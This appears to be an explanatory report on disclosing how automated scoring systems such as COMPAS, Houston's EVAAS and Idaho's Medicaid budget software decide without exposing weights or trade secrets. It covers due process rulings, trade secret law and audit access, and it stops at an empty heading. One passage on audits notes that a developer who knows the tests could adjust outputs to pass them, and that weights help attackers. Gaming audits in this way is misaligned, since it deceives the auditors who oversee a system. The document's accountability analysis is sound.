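# Disclosing how an AI system decides without exposing its weights, trade secrets or weak points

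## What decision logic is, and what disclosing it can endanger

A judge in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, used a risk score to help sentence Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report included his results from COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections departments place and supervise offenders. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, which cover misconduct before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. The judge cited the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record in ruling out probation, and imposed terms totaling six years of confinement and five of supervision. Loomis objected that he could not test the score without knowing how it was calculated, which Northpointe regards as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin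 v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let the sentence stand but required future presentence reports to warn judges of the secrecy and of doubts about the tool's accuracy.

Automated scoring has brought similar disputes to lending, hiring and school admissions. People judged by a system ask how it decided, and its owners reply that an answer would give away a trade secret, the model itself, or a way to attack or cheat it. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, a law-journal article on when secrecy about algorithms is justified, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that anyone designing a disclosure rule has to choose which information to release, when, to whom and on what legal ground. They reject the assumption, common on both sides of these disputes, that there is a single thing to hand over or withhold.

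Decision logic means the facts about how a system turns its inputs into a decision, at any level of detail. "Missed payments count against you" is a statement of decision logic, and so is a file holding every number in a neural network. The model is the procedure that turns the inputs into a decision. It may be a formula, a set of hand-written rules, or a neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations. The weights are the numbers in the model that a training program adjusts until the model's outputs fit past examples, called the training data. A simple score may have five weights, while a large neural network has billions, hardly any of which have a meaning that a lender could explain in a letter.

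An invented lender makes the distinctions easier to follow. It scores each applicant as

40 − 8 × (missed payments) + 2 × (years at address) + 0.5 × (age of account in years)

and approves at 30 or above. One applicant has three missed payments, three years at her address and a four-year-old account. Her score is 40 − 24 + 6 + 2 = 24, and the lender refuses her. With one missed payment fewer she would have scored 32. The weights are −8, 2 and 0.5, together with the starting value of 40. The pass mark of 30 is a business choice on top of the model.

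### The levels of disclosure

The lender could describe this refusal at nine levels, ordered roughly from least to most revealing. Like the lender, the error rates and the neural-network feature in the table are invented.

| Level | What the lender would disclose |
|---|---|
| Purpose and list of inputs | "We use an automated score to estimate whether applicants will repay. It takes in missed payments, years at the address and the age of the account." |
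| Accuracy and error rates by group | "Among past borrowers who repaid, the score would have refused 18% of those under 30 and 9% of the rest." |
| Reasons for one decision | "The main reason was your record of missed payments." |
| Counterfactual explanation | "With two missed payments instead of three, and everything else the same, we would have approved you." |
| General rule or point table | "Everyone starts at 40, loses 8 points per missed payment, gains 2 per year at the address and half a point per year of the account, and needs 30." |
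| Internal features | Nothing, because no intermediate quantity stands between inputs and score. A lender with a neural network might report that a feature its engineers had labelled "recent financial strain" was strongly active. |
| Source code | The program that fetches her records, does the sum and compares it with 30. |
| Training data | The repayment records of the past borrowers from which the lender derived its numbers. |
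| Weights | 40, −8, 2 and 0.5. |

A list of inputs lets a reader check whether the system uses anything unlawful or irrelevant. If the list also shows her own values, she can check whether the facts about her are right. Loomis had both, in a report that listed 21 questions with their answers, including twelve earlier arrests and four new charges or arrests while on probation, and he could have corrected any of them. But Citron noted in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*, written on the day of the ruling, that nobody on the defence side knew how much that history counted in the total. A defendant in that position can correct an arrest count without learning whether the correction matters.

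Outsiders can use error rates to check how well a system works, and for whom, without seeing its formula. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the ProPublica journalists Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what those defendants did over the next two years. COMPAS had predicted reoffending correctly 61% of the time, and violent reoffending only 20% of the time. It also wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones, though Northpointe, its developer, disputes this finding. Such figures cannot establish the cause of a disparity. The journalists inferred that being black raised a person's score even after allowing for criminal history, but Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that this inference rested on a wrong guess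 about how COMPAS uses age.

The reasons given for a single decision can disclose very little. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample refusal letters, and their checklist has an entry close to each of the invented lender's inputs: delinquent credit obligations, length of residence, limited credit experience. The creditor must name factors it actually used but need not describe how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. An applicant can tell which of her records to check, but little else.

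A feature attribution is a fuller kind of reason that shows how much each input raised or lowered the result. For the refused applicant, the obvious attribution is −24 for missed payments, +6 for the address and +2 for the account, which compares her with someone who has zero for every input. If the lender instead compares her with a typical applicant who has one missed payment, five years at the address, an eight-year-old account and a score of 46, her attributions become −16, −4 and −2. Her three years at the address now count against her, though the formula has not changed, so a reader needs to know the comparison to interpret the numbers.

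A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as an explanation an owner could give without describing the model's internal workings. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They prefer the smallest change that flips the result, but accept that giving several alternatives may help more. Besides the missed payment, the refused applicant has at least three alternatives: six years at the address, a sixteen-year-old account, or waiting about two years and five months with no further missed payments, since she is 6 points short and each year adds 2.5. Such statements help her to plan or to contest the result, but they do not let her judge whether the rule is fair,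 because an unfair rule also has true counterfactuals.

For that she needs the general rule, which would let her recompute her score and compare it with other people's. Northpointe had published part of it. Its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) names the five inputs to the violent-risk score (current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and employment problems, and past noncompliance) and prints the sum that combines them, with every weight written as "w". The guide also gives what amounts to a counterfactual, in which a man of 51, first arrested at 33, scores 3 out of 10 despite a history of violence, but would score 8 if he were 25 and first arrested at 16. Northpointe therefore withheld only part of the algorithm, chiefly the values of the weights and the way questionnaire answers combine into the three inputs that are themselves scales. The published formula may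 also be inaccurate, since Rudin and colleagues found that scores do not fall with age in the straight line it implies.

Neural networks differ from simple scores in how much a published rule reveals. The lender's point table and weights are the same four numbers, so publishing the rule reveals the whole model. COMPAS, which Rudin and colleagues stress is not a product of modern machine learning, is nearly as simple in its final step. A large neural network has no point table. Any short rule meant to summarise the network is an approximation, and the network's owner can publish it while keeping the weights secret.

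Internal features are quantities that a model computes on the way from input to output. The scales in COMPAS, such as "history of violence", are a hand-built version that condenses up to 137 questionnaire items. A neural network learns its features during training, and researchers have to find and label them afterwards. Disclosing these features could let a reader check whether a model relies on something missing from its list of inputs, such as a stand-in for race.

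Source code shows whether the program carries out the stated rule, and it settles details that the rule leaves open, such as whether a payment one day late counts as missed. A neural network's code alone reveals little about any decision, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights. Training data lets a reader check whether the past examples resemble the people the system is now used to assess. David Thompson, the defence expert in Loomis's case, raised the same question about the group against which COMPAS ranks each offender, saying that the judge did not know whether the group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. A reader who has the weights and the code to run them can repeat the decision exactly and try any other case.

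### What disclosure can endanger

Owners tend to give several reasons for secrecy at once. Cofone and Strandburg recount that New York City officials defended the secrecy of the school admissions lottery partly as trade secrecy and partly out of fear that parents would game it. These are separate worries, since a disclosure that helps a competitor may be useless to a parent, and vice versa.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The lender's point values could qualify, since a rival could copy them without collecting years of repayment records. The fact that the lender looks at missed payments could hardly qualify, because every lender does.

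Possession of the weights is a separate matter, although for the lender it comes to the same four numbers. Anyone with a copy of a large neural network's weights has a working product, and can run it out of the developer's sight, retrain it for purposes the developer forbids, or search it for weaknesses. Someone might learn how the developer trained the model without obtaining the weights, or run stolen weights without learning anything about the training. An auditor can also test a model without having a copy. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor runs any test on the model's inner workings through an interface that prevents copying the weights. Of the tests and techniques the paper lists for work on the model itself, this arrangement rules out only copying.

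Software security concerns flaws that let an intruder break in. The lender's code might reveal that its web form accepts unchecked input, which someone could use to alter records. That flaw is unrelated to how many points a missed payment deducts, so the lender could publish the few lines that compute the score and hold back the rest. Neural networks are harder to separate this way, because the weights themselves help an attacker. Casper and colleagues report that attacks using a model's internal calculations find damaging inputs more efficiently than attacks that only send queries.

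Gaming means changing one's inputs to get a better decision without changing what the decision is meant to measure. An applicant who keeps her parents' address on file after moving out is gaming the system, but one who reads the point table and starts paying on time is not, because she has become a better risk. Some inputs, such as age at first arrest, can't be gamed because people can't change them. Northpointe could lose a trade secret by publishing the weight on that input, but defendants would gain nothing to exploit. Error rates by group are even safer to disclose. Cofone and Strandburg hold that they raise no legitimate concern about gaming or trade secrecy, and would require owners to disclose them first.

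Disclosure threatens the privacy of people in the training data mainly when the data itself is released. The lender can publish its formula without exposing any past borrower, but publishing the data used to build it would expose thousands. But large neural networks can memorise fragments of their training data, so releasing their weights may also release those fragments.

### Four audiences

The danger also depends on who receives the information. The person affected by a decision needs only her own data, the reasons for the decision, and what would have changed it. But she may pass on whatever she learns, so a lender has to assume that applicants will compare their decision letters and that someone could piece together the formula from them.

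An expert bound to secrecy can see more. In litigation, this usually happens under a protective order, in which a court lets named people see confidential material for one case only. Such an expert could have recomputed Loomis's score and told the judge how much it depended on his arrests, without revealing any weights to Northpointe's competitors. A regulator or court can go further and inspect the material itself. When a judge does this without showing the material to the other side, it is called an in camera review.

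Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the gold-standard audience for disclosure because, in their view, these systems are ultimately accountable to it. But the public includes competitors and people who want to cheat the system, and most of its members could do little with source code. Disclosing to intermediaries, such as auditors and regulators, avoids those problems but creates others. Auditors may favor whoever pays them, an industry may win over its regulator, and anyone examining a machine-learning system needs to understand both data science and the field in which the system makes decisions.

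Researchers disagree about how much an outside examiner needs to see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs, as the minimum for an informative audit, and counts its lower risk to the owner as an advantage. Casper and colleagues answer that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination even if its underlying reasoning is biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the fault. The disagreement hardly matters for the lender's formula, because a few well-chosen queries would expose all four numbers, but it matters a great deal for a neural network, where no feasible number of queries covers the possible inputs.

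## Due process: what a person must be able to contest

Loomis based his appeal on due process, the constitutional guarantee that a government will not take a person's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure. The guarantee binds public bodies only. A private lender's duty to explain a refusal comes from statute, or in Europe from a separate right to an explanation. Against a sentencing court or a benefits agency, though, the argument for disclosure can start from the Constitution:

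1. A person who may lose liberty or a benefit must be able to contest the accuracy of what the government uses against them.
2. Nobody can contest the accuracy of a score without knowing how it weights its inputs.
3. So the government must disclose the weighting.

American courts readily accept the first premise. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had relied on part of a presentence report that the defence never saw. Wisconsin's court of appeals later applied the same reasoning to lesser sentences. The dispute in Loomis's case was over the other two steps.

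### What Loomis could check

Loomis's report showed his three scores as bars on a scale of one to ten. He argued that he was in Gardner's position, facing information he could not respond to, because the report did not connect the scores to the answers it listed about his record. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin disagreed, because he had the same report as the judge. He could check the answers in it and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong.

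The court barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court required that judges be cautioned in writing about secrecy and racial disparity, and also told that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, that it compares offenders with a national sample nobody has validated for Wisconsin, and that it was meant to help corrections staff, not sentencing judges. These warnings are sensible, but none of them helps anyone find a mistake in a particular score. A judge who reads that the weights are secret has reason to be wary but can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

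Nobody dissented, but two justices wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. At oral argument the justices repeatedly asked both sides how it works and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it without giving a reason. Abrahamson called the refusal a mistake, and would have required sentencing judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

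The outcome depended heavily on the sentencing judge's later statement that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. So the court was ruling on a score that, in its view, the judge had given "little or no weight". The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. In a later case, a court did order the handover of COMPAS's regression models, on grounds of trade secret law.

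### Whether checking the inputs is enough

A score can be inaccurate because the facts about the person are wrong, the software miscalculates, or the formula predicts poorly. Loomis's list of answers was enough to catch wrong facts. Error rates are better evidence of poor prediction than weights are. The weights matter for catching miscalculations and for knowing which facts are worth disputing.

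Loomis's case shows that a list of inputs doesn't reveal how a system uses them. Both sides knew COMPAS took account of sex. Loomis believed it treated being male as a risk factor. The State believed it scored everyone alike and then ranked each offender against others of the same sex. Neither side could prove this because the method was secret. The court approved the use of sex either way, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate.

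The judge also risked counting the same facts twice by giving Loomis's history and his risk scores as separate reasons for ruling out probation. Northpointe's guide says the scores rest largely on criminal history, so some of what the judge took for corroboration came from the same arrests, and only someone with the weights could tell how much.

Benefit programs offer clearer examples of errors that checking the inputs would not catch. In Arkansas, software decided how many hours of home care disabled people would get. The Markup (2020) reported that advocates found during a lawsuit that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, and that hundreds of people had lost hours as a result. One of them could have confirmed that her form recorded her diabetes correctly and still received too little care. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas add in *ARChoices*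 that, at a federal trial, the state's software and the founder of the scoring method produced different results for the same client. According to a case summary from Midpage (2015), Idaho's Medicaid agency changed the weights, variables and starting figure of its budget software in July 2011, and many disabled people's budgets then fell. Those whose needs had stayed the same could have checked every answer without finding the cause.

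The Wisconsin court's answer therefore fails when the error is in the calculation. Someone must be able to examine the calculation, but that could be an expert acting for the person affected, so she need not hold the weights herself. The central question in a dispute over Houston's schoolteachers was what happens when nobody can examine it.

### Withdrawing the score and leaving it secret

Between 2011 and 2015 the Houston school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS that compares the test score growth of a teacher's students with the state average. Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal for part of that period, and the district aimed to remove at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which never audited the scores. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued.

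The district had given each teacher a general account of the method and a list of the students linked to that teacher. It conceded that no teacher could reproduce a score from this. The teachers' own expert, who had far more access to the code, could not do so either. The scores depended on one another, so a teacher would have needed the data behind all of them to be sure of her own. The district told teachers that it could not correct one score alone, because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change every other teacher's report. Small errors could matter, since a teacher at −1.99 on the district's index got a better rating than one at −2.01.

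In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. Nobody had kept the controllers' urine samples. An appeals court ruled in 1982 that due process entitled them to test the samples themselves, and that hearing about the laboratory's general methods and questioning its director was no substitute. As the district pointed out, the controllers had not needed the laboratory's trade secrets, because another laboratory could have tested the samples. The teachers had no comparable way to check their scores. Their expert testified, without rebuttal, that nobody could check a score without SAS's equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions.

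This strongly supports the claim that contesting a score requires knowing how it works, but the court did not conclude that SAS must reveal its method. It wrote that if a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The argument for disclosure should therefore conclude that the government must either disclose enough for people to contest the score or stop using the score.

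The court had only refused the district's request to dispose of the due process claim without a trial, so its ruling was not final. The parties settled in October 2017, as Education Week (2017) reported. The American Federation of Teachers said that the settlement ended dismissals over these scores in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. Withdrawing a scoring system protects teachers from future scores, but those who have already left do not learn from it whether theirs were right.

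Houston had also argued, much as Wisconsin did, that the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer might ignore. The court did not believe this, because the district had set targets for removing low scorers. The two rulings differ largely because the courts disagreed about how much the score affected the decision. The evidence in the Houston case was better because it included written targets and termination letters, while the evidence in Wisconsin was a judge's later statement about what had influenced the sentence.

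The teachers lost their other constitutional claims. The court held that a government may rationally use "blunt tools", even if it accepted the teachers' criticisms of EVAAS. On this reading, the Constitution allows a government to use even a poor score, provided people can check it.

EVAAS is more elaborate than COMPAS but is not a large neural network. The lesson about checking still applies to such networks, because an examiner sworn to secrecy could rerun a decision and check it independently, as a second laboratory would.

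### Weighing secrecy against error

Courts usually decide how much procedure a person is owed by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 US Supreme Court case about ending disability benefits. A judge considers how much the person stands to lose, how likely they are to lose it by mistake under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that likelihood. The judge weighs these factors against the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard, but the test sets no numerical weights. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin did not work through the test in Loomis's case, but a federal court in Idaho did so for a secret scoring document.

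Idaho sets a yearly budget for each adult with a developmental disability who receives care at home or in the community under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. An assessor records the person's needs, and software converts them into dollars. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described the arithmetic in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, a 2016 ruling. For one participant, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 when the assessor entered her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and continued through the other fields. The software uses the same kind of formula as the invented lender.

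Some of the scores came from a copyrighted booklet. The assessor uses it to grade abilities such as copying a circle or asking for food to be passed, then transfers the totals by hand to worksheets. Idaho let participants look at the booklet's questions but not copy them, and its hearing officers would not make the agency produce the booklet at appeals. An executive of the publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, warned that copying would cost the company money and let people prepare for the test.

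The court found that a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Copying by hand could introduce mistakes, the assessor might have misjudged an ability, and no participant could prove an error in a document that the hearing officer would not look at. The court found that these risks outweighed the risk to the publisher. It added that issuing a protective order and releasing only the scoring pages and worksheets would remove most or all of the harm to the publisher. It ordered Idaho to draft a plan for participants to see the parts they needed and use them on appeal. Unlike the Texas court, it found a form of disclosure narrow enough to keep the score in use.

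Evidence about the budget software strengthened the case for safeguards. Idaho started with 3,512 records to build it but used only 733, mainly because the rest contained errors or gaps. The agency's own staff estimated that 10% to 15% of participants got inadequate budgets. When people could still ask for a human review, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. Idaho knew the software needed recalibrating every year but had not done it. The court held that this unreliability violated due process in its own right, which is hard to reconcile with the Texas court's tolerance for blunt tools.

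### What the notices left out

The Idaho case also produced the most detailed account of what an agency must tell someone whose benefit it cuts. The 2011 notices listed each participant's new, lower amount without giving a reason. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that such a notice was inadequate because it left people unable to prepare a defence.

By then the district judge, B. Lynn Winmill, had rejected a second version of the notice, which listed several factors that might have affected a budget. In *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*, the ACLU of Idaho, a civil-liberties group that represents the participants, quotes the ruling that the notice did not explain "which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget". The sample refusal reasons for American lenders would meet this standard.

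Winmill also rejected Idaho's third version, in 2016, because it let an assessor tick a box saying she had "verified" a change without writing down how. If an assessor lowered a participant's assessed need for help with dressing because of something a third party told her, the participant would learn that the dressing score had changed but could not challenge what the third party said. Winmill wanted the assessor to explain what she had relied on.

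Idaho could have supplied all of this without disclosing any weights. An agency with a neural network could supply much of it too, by running the same answers through its old and new models. For example, if a participant's budget drops from $30,000 to $24,000, the agency can put last year's answers through this year's model. If the result is $26,000, then $4,000 of the cut comes from the new model and $2,000 from her new answers. Putting the new answers through the old model might divide the cut differently, so the agency should say which method it used. This works for any model whose old version the agency has kept, but it cannot establish that the new version is right.

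Even a perfect notice would have been of little use to many participants. Nearly 39% had no legal guardian or conservator, and a service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. The court therefore required Idaho to obtain a commitment from a competent helper before confirming any cut. It also told the agency to define "health and safety", because appeals often depended on that phrase and Idaho had never explained it.

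In a partial settlement, the two sides agreed to disclose the agency's budget methods, models and tools to participants and the public, with redactions only for identifying details or legal privilege. Idaho had built the software itself, so the agreement did not expose a vendor's formula, and it did not cover the copyrighted booklet. Despite this disclosure, the ACLU of Idaho reports in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state has yet to introduce a fair new system, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

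In January 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, instead of nurses' judgment, to set hours of home care. The plaintiffs in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* alleged that their hours fell by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of the case. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them in November 2017. By the department's own account, the trial judge ruled the following May that the state's public notice of the rule had not described the nature and significance of the new method. The ruling was about rulemaking, so it concerned what an agency must tell the public before using an algorithm, not what it must tell a person whose hours have been cut.

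An agency can easily satisfy such a remedy without changing the algorithm. The department adopted an emergency rule and kept using the formula. The trial judge held it in contempt, but the state's supreme court overturned that finding five to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. In a related federal case, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), another recipient, Ethel Jacobs, won her claims about the notice sent to her but lost her claims that the program lacked ascertainable standards.

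### Machine output as evidence at trial

Trials have stricter rules. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party must show that its expert's opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to those rules, noted that this test might not apply if a party offered software output through a witness who only ran the software. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to the output.

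The committee redrafted the proposal in May 2026. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. The committee adds in a draft note that judges should consider whether independent evaluators have access to the system, and whether the opposing side has received as much information about how and why the process works as a human expert would have to disclose.

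The note's most important passage for neural networks concerns systems that nobody can explain. It argues that judges should usually find the reliability of these systems unproven, but that a party could overcome this by having an expert describe the training and produce validation studies with a low error rate. Substituting testing for explanation is a reasonable way to decide whether a system works in general, but it would not have told the Houston teachers what they wanted to know, which was whether their own scores contained a mistake.

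The proposal has stalled. The committee decided against another round of public comment, and in June its parent committee sent the rule back for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in August that a conference was planned for the fall and that the American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version is more than three years from taking effect. The rule would not have helped Loomis, because it covers evidence at trial. The Wisconsin court declined to test COMPAS against the standard for expert evidence because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

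### The minimum these cases support

The rulings come from different courts applying different laws, and no single one requires everything below. A government that wanted to satisfy them all would have to tell the person affected:

- that it used a score, what the score was designed for, and how much it counted in the decision;
- which facts about her went into it, and where the assessor got any that did not come from her;
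- which of those facts changed the result and, if a benefit has fallen, whether her answers or the method changed;
- what she would have to prove on appeal;
- which population the score has been tested on, and any known doubts about its accuracy for people like her.

An agency can state all of this without releasing any model weights, but she still could not check the calculation, and courts disagree on whether she must be able to. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence even though he could not check his score. The Texas and Idaho rulings support a stricter rule for scores that largely decide the outcome. Under that rule, someone acting for the person must be able to verify the calculation, with a protective order if necessary. If the vendor refuses, the government must make the decision without the score.

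## Trade secrets: what is protected, and from whom

The Wisconsin court accepted Northpointe's description of COMPAS as a trade secret without asking which parts of the tool were still secret or who could profit from learning them.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in American federal courts over stolen trade secrets. Its definition of a trade secret, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers almost any kind of business or technical information, including formulas, compilations and program code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Article 2(1) of *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets much the same conditions: secrecy, commercial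 value that results from it, and reasonable steps to preserve it.

Both definitions depend on who lacks the information. The European test concerns people "within the circles that normally deal with the kind of information in question". A scoring method that every credit analyst knows is therefore not a secret, even if no borrower has heard of it. The American test concerns "another person who can obtain economic value" from the information. Until 2016, the American text referred to "the public". The new wording ties a secret's value to what somebody else could earn from it, which became important when Northpointe tried to keep its formula from a critic.

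### Which parts of a model qualify

The table applies these tests to the invented lender and to a large neural network. In each case the owner must also have guarded the information.

| Part | The lender's score | A large neural network |
|---|---|---|
| List of inputs | Weak claim, since every lender looks at missed payments and refusal letters name the factors. | Plausible only for an unusual input or combination of inputs. |
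| Weights | Plausible, unless rivals can easily work out the numbers. | Strong, unless the developer has released them. |
| Training data | Strong for repayment records that no rival holds. | Strong for a private collection. Plausible for the selection and mix of public sources, but not for a public web page taken alone. |
| Code | Weak for the few lines that do the sum. | Plausible for the developer's own training methods, weak for standard components. |
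| Thresholds | Plausible but of modest value, since the pass mark would show rivals how much risk the lender accepts. | The same, where the owner turns a score into a decision. |

The European definition of a trade secret covers information that is not generally known "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so a developer could claim protection for a particular mix of sources even if each source is public.

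The lender's weights are less secure than they look because American law does not treat reverse engineering as improper. If the lender printed each applicant's score in her letter, four applicants with suitably different records could pool their letters, write down four equations and solve them for the four weights. A rival could lawfully do the same, and a court might then decide that the weights were readily ascertainable and had never been a trade secret. Nobody could recover a billion weights that way, so a neural network's owner has a stronger claim than the owner of a simple score.

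In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, a commentary on the California lawsuit discussed below, Hattingh (2026) observes that companies can more easily claim trade secret protection for "nuts and bolts" information than for general descriptions, because a rival can copy the specifics.

### Publication and disclosure in confidence

Publication ends a trade secret because anyone can then learn the information without doing anything wrong. If the lender posts its point table online, a rival can start using it immediately, and taking the page down will not make the table secret again.

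The lender can show its weights to employees, an auditor or a court's expert under a duty of confidence and keep its trade secret, because the law requires only reasonable measures to protect secrecy. Someone who learns a secret in circumstances that oblige her to keep it commits misappropriation, the legal wrong in trade secret law, if she uses or reveals it without consent. So does a third party who uses it knowing that it came from someone who owed such a duty. But if the expert leaks the weights and they spread widely, the lender loses the trade secret, even though it can seek damages from her.

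The law also does not guarantee that rivals will learn nothing. Elon Musk's company xAI accused its competitor OpenAI of hiring away engineers to obtain source code and other secrets. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed the suit for the second time because asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

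### Northpointe and its critic

The fullest test of disclosure in confidence involved COMPAS. In 2018, eight people serving life sentences in New York for crimes committed before they turned 18 sued the commissioners of the state's parole board. State regulations require the board to consider COMPAS scores and to give reasons when it refuses release contrary to them. One plaintiff, L'Mani Delima, was 26, and the board had refused him parole three times. COMPAS gave him a high score for risk of felony violence, although he was only thirteen when convicted.

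The US Supreme Court has held that people in their position must have a meaningful opportunity for release based on maturity and rehabilitation. They argued that COMPAS sometimes counted youth against them, and that the commissioners relied on COMPAS without knowing whether it did so. Northpointe's earlier documents confirmed that age was an input but did not give its weight.

In February 2021, Magistrate Judge Judith McCarthy of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York issued the kind of order that Loomis never got. In *Flores v. Stanford*, she required Northpointe to hand over the regression models for its general and violent reoffending scales, which would show how inputs such as age combine into a score. She also ordered disclosure of the norm group data, a collection of offender records from several jurisdictions that Northpointe uses to build the models and to convert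 scores into the form parole commissioners see. With the data, the plaintiffs could examine whom COMPAS compares people with, a question Loomis's expert had raised.

Northpointe had to release this material, but only under a protective order. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(c) lets a judge limit disclosure for "good cause", and the party that wants the limit must show a specific and serious injury. The judge also weighs both sides' interests. The order restricted the material to "attorney's and expert's eyes only". Eight named lawyers could read it but could not show it to their clients, discuss it with them or file it publicly. They could use it only for the lawsuit and had to return or destroy it afterwards. An expert could see it only if Northpointe consented in writing or the court overruled its objection.

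The plaintiffs chose Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who had already tried, with colleagues, to infer from public data how COMPAS uses age. Northpointe refused consent, telling the court that giving her access would threaten its "very existence". It cited her public remarks that there should be no business model for COMPAS and that someone should put the company out of business. Rudin had also said she wanted to know what was inside the product.

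Judge McCarthy ruled for the plaintiffs in September 2021. Courts in such disputes consider whether the recipient takes part in competitive decision-making or does scientific research on the subject, and how likely she is to accidentally reveal the material. They also consider the hardship that excluding her would cause, the timing and scope of the restriction, and whether other experts have the same skills.

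The judge found that Rudin had never worked for a rival of Northpointe and had no plans to. Courts usually worry about experts who advise a competitor, because an expert who has seen one company's formula can't forget it while helping another design a product. Rudin had no say in any competitor's choice of algorithm, and she recommended models that anyone could inspect. The judge paid less attention to her scientific research on predicting reoffending, although the test mentions research as well as business.

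Accidental disclosure seemed unlikely because the material consisted of specific values, which people do not let slip in conversation. A deliberate leak also seemed unlikely because Rudin had promised under oath to obey the order, had handled confidential data before, and would damage her career by breaking her word. The judge reasoned that any injury to Northpointe would be financial, so an injunction or damages could usually remedy it. She found Rudin's remarks troubling but not evidence of bad faith. Rudin could keep arguing that COMPAS should be public without using any number from it.

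Excluding her would have hurt the plaintiffs badly, because their lawyers had the models but could not interpret them, and finding and briefing a replacement would have delayed a case already more than three years old. Northpointe objected that only Delima had a high score. The judge answered that the weight on youth mattered to all the plaintiffs' claims, whatever their total scores.

Her ruling did not establish that the models were trade secrets. The plaintiffs had been willing to assume they were. They first suggested otherwise at oral argument, noting that Northpointe had already published the inputs, but the judge rejected the point as too late. Courts may often leave this question unexamined because the two sides usually draft protective orders together. Stanford Law School's *New Data on an Old Problem* (2024) describes research finding that most federal judges rejected no agreed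 orders in ten years.

The judge also required Rudin to receive the material on paper, and she could not copy, scan or "manipulate" it or use it in other work. A regression formula is still useful on paper, because a reader can see the weight on age and recompute a score by hand. A large set of offender records is much less useful, because checking whether it suits juvenile offenders takes statistical analysis. Providing a neural network only on paper would defeat the purpose of disclosure. A billion weights printed at 500 to a page would fill two million pages, and an expert would learn little from them without running the network on a computer.

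The dispute over Rudin did not lead to a public answer about how COMPAS treats youth. If Rudin found that COMPAS penalises youth, the protective order prevents her from telling the public. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Flores v. Stanford*, which still lists the case as ongoing, the court denied class certification in February 2023 but left the plaintiffs free to ask again, and the parties were in mediation that May. In 2025 New York proposed a new standard of review for parole applicants imprisoned for crimes they committed when young, and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law (2025) at New York University supported the proposal. It is unclear whether the lawsuit prompted it.

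### A competitor, a critic and an adversary

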